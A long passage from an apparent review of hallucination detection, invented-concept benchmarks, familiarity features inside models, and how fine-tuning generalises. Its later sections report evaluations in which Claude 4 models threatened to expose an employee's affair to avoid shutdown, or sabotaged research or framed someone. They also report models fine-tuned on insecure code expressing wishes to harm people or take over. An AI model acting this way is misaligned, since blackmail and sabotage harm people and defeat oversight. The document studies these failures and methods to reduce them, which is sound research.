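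Developers can also train a model to make its errors easier to detect. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama-3-8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on one set of questions. They fine-tuned models to express the same answer in varied ways, which made wrong answers vary in meaning too. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.732 to 0.839, although ordinary SFT alone brought it to 0.803. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a more direct method, using RL to reward right answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them.

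### Asking about things that do not exist

A tester can also ask about something invented. The model cannot have learned any facts about it, so any details it gives must be false, even if it repeats them each time it is asked.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) builds 62,411 invented concepts out of real ones. To make a scientific, medical or legal term, a program replaced half the words in an existing term, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events, places and creative works, it joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase, which produced "Battle for Wagner" and a conference named "Methods in Intelligent Human". It then discarded every concept that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search on some of the remaining concepts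 suggested that 4.6 percent did exist, but excluding these did not change the findings.

Some of the questions ask whether the thing exists. Others ask what it means, or when or where it originated, which assumes that it exists. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, and every other reply counted as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on every concept and the rest on smaller selections. The table gives hallucination rates for some of these models on a selection of about 1,000 invented terms.

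| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

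Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely claimed that an invented term existed when the question raised the possibility that it did not, but when asked what the terms meant, it explained about four in ten. This fits the imitation argument, since example answers to "What does X mean?" nearly always contain a definition. The rates for meaning probably overstate the problem, though, because some meanings can be worked out from the name. For example, anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug can work out what the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" would mean. Nobody can work out a date or a place from the name, so the last two columns are better evidence that the model makes up answers.

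Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rates generally fell as model size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B explained 50.9 percent of the invented terms, about twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter model.

Models also invent details when they write code. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked gpt-oss 120B to implement a nonexistent "Hirsch-Tanaka" method. The model described the method in the style of a research paper and credited it to a mix of real and made-up authors.

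A low rate can come from general caution. The models that most often declined to answer about invented concepts, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more often on common real ones, so a tester needs to ask about real concepts too, for comparison. Abstentions can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen found false or made-up claims in 11 of the 64 they read. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that it knew of no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", but then described a related incident that had not happened.

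### From invented concepts to rare real ones

Users seldom ask about invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry, so the test is useful mainly if it predicts how models behave on obscure concepts that do exist. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and common real ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, type of question and type of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare concepts and at only 0.306 with those for common ones.

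The models also declined questions about invented and rare concepts in similar ways, such as by admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had mistyped a name. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the thing existed and declined only to give a detail such as a date.

This is good evidence that a model that readily answers questions about invented things will also readily answer questions about obscure real ones. It does not show how many of its answers about real things are false, because the comparison counted abstentions and did not check facts. A model may have learned enough about a concept from a handful of documents to answer correctly, and abstaining would lose that answer.

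### Two hundred invented bacteria

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on 57 models. They invented 200 names of bacterial species, 50 of each of four kinds: pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), invented Latin ("*Solispira lumina*"), a real genus with an invented species name ("*Mycobacterium ferrum*"), and an invented genus with a real species name ("*Temporibacter coli*"). They asked each model to rate its knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, and told it to answer "NA" if the name was not a real or recognised species.

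Any rating other than "NA" counted as a hallucination. The rate was 0.5 percent for gpt-5-nano, 2.5 percent for gpt-5, 92 percent for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, and about a third across all models. The test counts a milder error than PhantomBench does, because a model failed if it claimed to know a species, even if it invented no facts about it.

Some models still claimed knowledge of most of the names when they were allowed to answer "NA". With the shortest prompt, llama-3-8b-instruct claimed knowledge of 98 percent of them. A longer prompt that told it when to answer "NA" lowered this only to 97.5 percent. The longest prompt, which also defined each level of knowledge using criteria such as the number of scientific articles, lowered it to 74 percent.

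### What the spread implies about training

None of the 57 models could have learned facts about the invented species, so missing facts alone cannot explain why one model almost always answered "NA" and another almost never did. Size alone cannot explain it either, since the best and worst models are both small members of their families. The models must differ in whether they detect that a name is unfamiliar, perhaps through internal signals of familiarity, or in how they have learned to respond when it is. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference, because Kang and colleagues produced both behaviours in one base model by changing only the unfamiliar examples or the reward. But the 57 models also differ in pretraining, and their developers have not published enough about the fine-tuning data to separate the causes.

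Further training can raise or lower the hallucination rate, so more text about a field evidently does not teach a model where its knowledge of the field ends. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 90 percent of PhantomBench's questions about invented medical terms, while MedGemma 4B, its medical version, did so on 47 percent. On invented legal terms, the rate was 64 percent for Mistral 7B and 90 percent for SaulLM 7B, its legal version.

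*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a more controlled case, in which researchers trained a model on documents that confidently described nonexistent things. They measured how much more probability the model gave to "real" for real things than for invented things of the same type. Training reduced this difference from 0.938 to 0.620 but left the model's knowledge of real things intact. Confident text about invented things can therefore weaken a model's ability to tell them from real ones. These documents were deliberately false, so whether ordinary fine-tuning data has the same effect remains open.

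Even the worst rates do not show that a model must invent answers when it lacks facts, because the same kind of network, trained to predict text and then fine-tuned, can reject 199 of 200 invented names.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The test that takes the least computation is to ask for a confidence estimate along with the answer, since it needs only one reply. Like semantic entropy, it gives a score for each question, whereas a test with invented names gives a rate for the model as a whole. But the stated number may be as much a learned habit as the confident tone, and in small chat models it often is. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

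Larger models vary. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They scored the replies with the Brier score, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models scored worse than guessing would, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

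Calibration depended on the kind of question. On questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, the models usually stated about 25 percent confidence, and even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident. But Flash-Lite was severely overconfident when asked for facts such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Its stated confidence took account of whether anyone could answer from memory, but not of the limits of its own memory of a well-known text.

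For detecting guesses by strong models, stated confidence can work better than a small number of repeated samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 99 TriviaQA questions.

| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
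| Agreement with three further samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of the two | 0.973 | 0.926 |

All three further samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These figures are uncertain because there were so few errors, and three samples make a weak test because agreement can take only four values. Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, between 4 and 9 percent of the answers crossed an 80 percent threshold. A developer who wants a product to withhold doubtful answers therefore has to set the threshold using the product's exact prompt.

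A broader comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), tested 24 methods that use only a model's visible output, on four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every case, but those that combined several signals, such as stated confidence and agreement between samples, did well in most cases. If a model repeats an error and states it with high confidence, combining these signals will not reveal the error, and only another model or an outside source can.

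## How the network tells familiar names from unfamiliar ones

A model that rejects 199 of 200 invented bacteria must have some way to tell invented names from real ones. Researchers have found a signal inside several models that distinguishes the two. In some models it influences whether the model answers or declines, while others seem not to use it.

### Finding features and steering with them

At each layer, a network represents every token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning because each one plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each state x from a small number of recurring patterns:

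x ≈ b + Σ a_j · d_j

Each pattern d_j is a "feature", a_j is how active it is, and b is a constant. Most features are inactive at any moment. For example, the autoencoder in Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes each state of Qwen3-1.7B, a list of 2,048 numbers, with 50 of 32,768 possible features. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. To test its influence, they compare the model's outputs with and without steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to the state while the model runs (x + α · d_j) or removing the pattern.

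### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database. They gave base models unfinished sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. They then scored every feature at the last token of the name:

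s = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

To find features for known names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They judged each feature by its worst category, so a feature for unknown names had to work for songs as well as for players. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the feature for known names, while "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the one for unknown names. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had similar pairs of features.

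The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question about unknown names. Adding the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. The model normally gave LeBron James's birthplace as Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown-name feature added, it replied that it could not provide personal details like birthplaces. It normally declined to say when Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, was born. With the known-name feature added, it gave the date 1 August 1994. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

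Part of the effect may come from how the network retrieves facts. Some attention heads in the later layers carry information from the name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads drew more on known names than on unknown ones, and adding the unknown-name feature made them draw less even on a known name.

### Why fine-tuning seems to reuse an existing signal

Gemma 2 learned to decline such questions in fine-tuning, which included examples that encourage this. But Ferrando and colleagues found both features using autoencoders trained on the base model's states, so the signal existed before fine-tuning. Adding it to the chat model affected whether the model declined. They infer that fine-tuning connected the existing signal to the new behaviour of declining.

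A signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones would plausibly be useful to a base model. After "was born in the city of", the model should put most of its probability on one city if it has learned the fact and spread it over many if it has not. Such a signal would also help explain why the model in Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions that were not in its training examples. This is easier to learn if the model's internal states already differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

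*H-Neurons* (2025) uses a different method and also supports an origin before fine-tuning. It identified individual neurons in chat models whose activity predicts hallucinations, and the same neurons predicted hallucinations in the corresponding base models.

### A "can't answer" response that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

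To trace the difference, the researchers built a more readable copy of the network with 30 million features and followed which features influenced the first word of the reply. They describe the following mechanism:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which favour an opening such as "I apologize". Declining is therefore the default.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" group.
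3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, features linked to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups.
4. The question about sport activates features that favour naming a sport. They prevail for Jordan, and the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses the default for Batkin, so the model declines.

Steering the original model mostly confirmed this account. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But boosting the "unfamiliar name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity.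 They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

### A familiar name without the facts

The default can fail when the model recognises a name but has not learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper when asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

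Several of the features that Michael Jordan's name had activated were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers reduced their activity enough, the model declined to answer. These features responded to the person rather than to the particular fact requested. With the default refusal suppressed, the model produced a plausible answer from what it had learned about Karpathy, that he works on deep learning.

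Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested a related idea on 12,293 questions. A model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu because his name and Chicago often appear together in its training text. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer. They counted an error as "associated" with the name if this changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise.

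In LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors made up about 1 percent of all errors for the least popular names and 29 percent for the most popular. Methods that use internal signals to detect errors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. After the model was trained to decline, it did so for 33 percent of associated errors and 82 percent of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. Their sorting rule classes errors as associated if they resemble correct recall in one respect, so some similarity is built in. But the internal representations of the names, which the rule did not use, were about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers.

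### Models that have the signal but never decline

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) looked for a familiarity signal in twelve chat models from four families, using 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones. Probes trained on the models' states from before they began to answer could distinguish real names from invented ones in every family. The table shows results for the largest model of each family on a subset of the names, with five answers per name.

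| Model | AUROC of the probe, real against invented | Answers declined, real names | Answers declined, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0% | 0% |

Three of the four models never declined, although their states contained enough information to recognise most of the invented names. This helps with the open question about the invented bacteria, because it shows that a model can have a usable signal and still answer every time. Some of the signal may be about spelling, since a classifier using only the names' letters reached 0.786. Gemma's behaviour also depended on more than familiarity. It declined 52 to 64 percent of the time for real people, depending on their profession, and 3 percent of the time for cities, which suggests that it learned to be cautious about biographies.

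Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B using the average difference between its states for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the share of well-known athletes the model declined to write about from 24 to 100 percent. Steering the other way lowered the share for obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Steering with random patterns of the same size never made it decline and often garbled its text. The test covered one model and 42 athletes of each kind, and Brzezinka calculated the difference from the same athletes used in the test.

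Only some models decline by default. In Kazei's tests, Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the obscure older questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei found a feature linked to declining but none that marked invention, and suggests that this model invents an answer through its normal answering process when the fact is missing. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5 percent of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that fine-tuning determines which response is the default. That fits the other evidence, but the models also differ in pretraining.

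Kazei's steering also shows that an answer can begin like a refusal without becoming one. Strong steering made Qwen3-1.7B begin 97 percent of its previously wrong answers with words typical of refusals, mostly "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30 percent became actual refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer. Making the model start with those words without changing its internal state gave about the same result.

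### Whether the model normally uses the feature

Steering shows that a feature can change behaviour, but strong steering may do so in ways that never occur in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues added patterns about twice as large as the model's entire internal state. In one example, Gemma 2 2B first said that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. It declined to answer at moderate steering strengths, called him a professional soccer player at a higher strength, and then produced broken text.

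Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same features at levels that occur naturally. They paired questions about known and unknown names and copied a feature's value from one question to the other. The share of the normal difference that this reproduces is

ρ = (rate of declining with the copied value − normal rate for known names) / (normal rate for unknown names − normal rate for known names)

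A value of 1 would mean the feature alone accounts for the difference. The table shows the results for the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature track unfamiliar names? | Separate known from unknown names | AUROC 0.745 |
| Can it change behaviour? | Steer as strongly as Ferrando and colleagues did | Declining rises from 33% to 79% |
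| Is its natural value enough to make the model decline? | Copy the value from an unknown name to a known one | 12% of the normal difference |
| Does declining depend on it? | Copy the value from a known name to an unknown one | 7% of the normal difference |

Copying the value to known names made the model decline only about 3 percentage points more often, compared with a normal difference of 27.7 points, and this small increase could be chance. The known-name feature did little better. The same researchers used the method with a different pattern and raised refusals of other instructions by 29 points, so the method can detect effects at natural levels.

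The familiarity signal may be spread more widely than one feature. When Che and Li instead used the average difference between states for known and unknown names, copying it to known names reproduced 27 percent of the difference in Gemma and 89 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying in the other direction removed 61 percent in Gemma but only 7 percent in Llama, perhaps because other parts of that network carry the same information. These results weaken the claim that fine-tuning attached refusal to the feature Ferrando and colleagues found, but not the broader claim that base models already separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

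Later work on hallucination neurons ran into a similar problem. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that switching them off in three models changed the hallucination rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that they affected accuracy more than random neurons did, but found no evidence that they were the only neurons involved. *H-Neurons* had measured compliance instead, and found that boosting the neurons increased it, for example by making models more likely to accept false premises.

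In Qwen3.6-27B, the largest open model among these studies, Vicentino (*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*) found a feature that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe reached 0.887, but the difference could be due to chance. Che and Li report that steering this single feature did not improve the model's calibration, and that removing several features made it hallucinate more.

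A developer who only needs to detect unfamiliar names can therefore use a probe, whether or not the model relies on the signal. A probe works before the model writes anything, so a product could use it to send questions about unfamiliar names to a search engine. It will still miss cases like Karpathy's, where the name is familiar but the fact is missing.

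## Testing behaviour on requests the training conversations did not cover

A probe for unfamiliar names can show a developer that a model lacks a fact, but it cannot detect that a user has made a kind of request that was absent from the fine-tuning conversations. The model may have learned everything it needs for such a request during pretraining, in which case the uncertainty is about how it will behave.

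Fine-tuning on one kind of request can affect how a model handles many others. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on narrow sets of requests, such as requests for poems. The models then followed other instructions too. When asked for a recipe, they wrote one that did not read like a poem. Models trained on answers alone, with the requests removed, also learned to follow instructions. The researchers also produced this behaviour without fine-tuning, by adjusting a base model's output with three hand-written rules. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

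Base models evidently already link requests to suitable answers, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. But recipes are an easy case, because pretraining text contains many of them and most are alike. It is much harder to predict how a model will respond if it is managing a company's email and discovers that a manager is committing fraud, because characters in stories, news reports and forum posts react to such discoveries in very different ways.

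### How to build the test

Setting aside a random tenth of the fine-tuning examples does not test a new kind of request. If the data contains 1,000 requests for crossword clues and 100 of them go into the test, the other 900 still teach the model to write clues. A proper test takes four steps:

1. The tester removes every request of the chosen kind from the fine-tuning data, along with close relatives such as riddles.
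2. The tester checks for leaks, by searching the remaining data for similar requests and by comparing the date of the pretraining text with the date when the test became public.
3. The developer trains a comparison model in the same way, but without the examples whose effect is in question.
4. The tester scores both models on requests at several distances from those examples.

For the second step, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) used models pretrained before the company published the test scenarios, so the models could not have read about the test.

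The results are easier to compare as a share of failures removed. If the comparison model fails at a rate f₀ and the trained model at a rate f₁, the share is

R = (f₀ − f₁) / f₀

Suppose training cuts the failure rate from 40 to 4 percent on requests close to the examples and from 40 to 36 percent on distant ones. R, the fraction of failures removed, is 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, so the model has learned little that applies beyond its examples. A tester who looked only at the first group would think the problem was almost solved.

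Researchers who try many sets of training data and keep the one that scores best on requests the training conversations did not cover have partly fitted the model to those requests. They therefore need another test that they did not use to choose the data.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes a theory of how models respond to requests outside their fine-tuning examples. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by and about many kinds of people and characters. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to predict how someone who wants the job would act. In this theory, fine-tuning then selects and refines one character, called the Assistant, and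 the model responds to requests outside the examples as that character plausibly would.

The theory gives a rule for predicting the effect of a training example: ask what sort of character would give this answer to this request. In its strictest form, the rule is Bayes' theorem. Let c be a possible character, x a request and y the answer in the training example. The example changes the probability of the character according to

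P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Suppose there are only two possible characters, a conscientious programmer with a probability of 99 percent and a saboteur with 1 percent. The training answer contains a hidden security flaw that the user did not ask for. The conscientious programmer would write such code 1 percent of the time and the saboteur 80 percent. After one example, the saboteur's probability is

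0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.45

After a second example, the probability of the saboteur is 0.98. The model would then also answer questions about politics or medicine as a saboteur might, although no example mentioned those subjects. But if the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters would have supplied it about equally often, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

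Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour on unrelated requests. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Other researchers found that this effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

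A model can also learn about its character from plain description. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training included no examples of an assistant doing so.

Studies of models' internal states also provide evidence. In fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful, Wang and colleagues found a feature that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The harmful behaviour became more common when they strengthened this feature and less common when they suppressed it. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal states that separates the Assistant from other characters. Base models have the same direction, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.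 Emotional conversations could move a chat model along this direction, away from the Assistant.

### Where the theory may fail

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the network only simulates the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it has acquired goals in training and plays the character to pursue them. An intermediate possibility is that fine-tuning creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

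Suppose a base model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Fine-tuning then trains the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, but the network would still store the facts. A tester who reads only the replies could not tell whether the model was playing a lying Alice or a sincere Bob.

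Some requests are so unlike the training conversations that a chat model stops answering as the assistant character and continues the text as a base model would. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued with Python code, because that text often occurs in programs. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

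Fine-tuning affects some text outside the chat format. When given an unformatted list of instructions for making anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject instead of continuing the list. Marks and colleagues therefore think the strict version of the theory, in which a chat model still only predicts text, is probably too strong. Researchers have also found features that exist only after fine-tuning, though in one study these made up less than 1 percent of the total.

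The theory is hard to refute because apparent counterexamples can be attributed to a model's lack of ability. For example, chat models make mistakes that no human character would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the network's inability to portray a competent character. That may be right, but the theory then needs support from predictions made in advance. The evidence from internal features may also be biased, as they acknowledge, if features carried over from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones. The theory may also become less accurate as developers use more computation for RL, which can teach behaviour that no character in the pretraining text displayed.

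### Training on advice, and testing on action

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to correct a serious failure of the Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, a model working through a company's emails learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models often threatened to expose the affair. Two similar tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

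The researchers concluded that the safety training was too narrow. Nearly all of it consisted of chats without tools, whereas the tests required the model to act on its own with access to email. They suggest that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories. In one of the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if this explanation were correct.

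They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests.

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the tests, in which the model behaves acceptably | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
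| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewriting of the answers | About 3 million | 19% |

The second row is surprising because about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation removed less than a third of the failures. The advice examples were much less like the tests, since the user had the dilemma and the model only discussed it, with no tools and nothing at stake for itself. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger made of dilemmas resembling the tests.

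Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model generalises better when its examples explain why an action is right. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. The researchers produced the better answers to the test-like dilemmas by giving the model temporary instructions to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. For the advice, Claude rewrote each answer while shown the relevant part of its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. These steps could have changed the content of the answers as well as the amount of reasoning.

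A separate automated audit covered a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. A near-perfect test score is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in other situations if the developer trained the model on similar cases.

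Training on documents can also change behaviour. The researchers trained a base model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, then on ordinary chat examples. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of the documents remained after RL aimed at preventing harm. Test scores also improved slightly faster when the RL requests included descriptions of tools that the model did not need, which suggests that the absence of tools had been part of the gap in coverage.

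Anthropic's researchers developed both the training and the tests, and they compared many datasets on the same three scenarios. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and do not fully understand why the methods work. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the three scenarios, but the researchers caution that it could still act harmfully in other situations.

### An effect that faded with distance

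OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result for a similar method. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and made three versions. The first trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose the responsible action. The second trained on the same number of documents in which they choose the harmful one, and the third trained on neither set. All three then had the same SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

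| Test | Relation to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about AI conduct | The same questions had served as the basis for the documents | The version with good examples did best and the one with bad examples worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from a textbook on AI safety | Same format, slightly different content | The same order, with smaller differences |
| Seven tests of chat answers | Different format and situations | Good and bad examples led to similar scores on five tests and to opposite rankings on the other two |
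| Tests of models acting as agents | Furthest from the documents | No significant difference on average |

On the chat tests, both versions with extra documents did at least as well as the version without them. The researchers suggest that reading about AI misconduct of either kind may make the subject more prominent, so that the model learns good behaviour more readily in RL. The documents may instead have made the models better at recognising tests. Neither explanation requires the model to copy the characters it read about, so the chat results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the persona selection model.

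The study contradicts Kutasov and colleagues less directly than its title might suggest. Blackmail was one of the two chat tests on which the versions differed, and there the good examples produced better behaviour than the bad ones. The companies' documents also differed, with Anthropic's describing Claude's own intended character in detail and OpenAI's presenting fictional scenarios about various AI systems. Anthropic's later RL rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions. OpenAI's researchers add that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but that seems a less likely explanation, since Kutasov and colleagues measured a clear improvement from 14 million tokens of stories.

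Trained behaviour sometimes carries over to new requests when developers target a failure they can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark not used in the search, in multi-turn conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But all these tests looked for failures the researchers had already identified, and users may encounter others that nobody thought to measure.

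In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is one of the three researchers who proposed the persona selection model, so he is not writing as an opponent. He based his judgement on experience within one company and gave no failure rate. His judgement is compatible with the success of the advice examples, because a method can work well on the cases researchers have studied even if most attempts to shape behaviour do not.

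### Questions about the model itself

Users often ask a chat model who made it, how large it is, what it likes and whether it has experiences. Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning fully covers these questions. The pretraining text was written before the model was finished, so it contains little or nothing about that model but a lot about earlier ones. Fine-tuning usually teaches the model its name and who made it, but cannot include every question a user might ask.

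| Question | What the answer could be based on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who made you? | Fine-tuning examples or the product's instructions | The developer's records |
| How many parameters do you have? | Nothing about this model, unless the developer supplied the figure | The developer's records |
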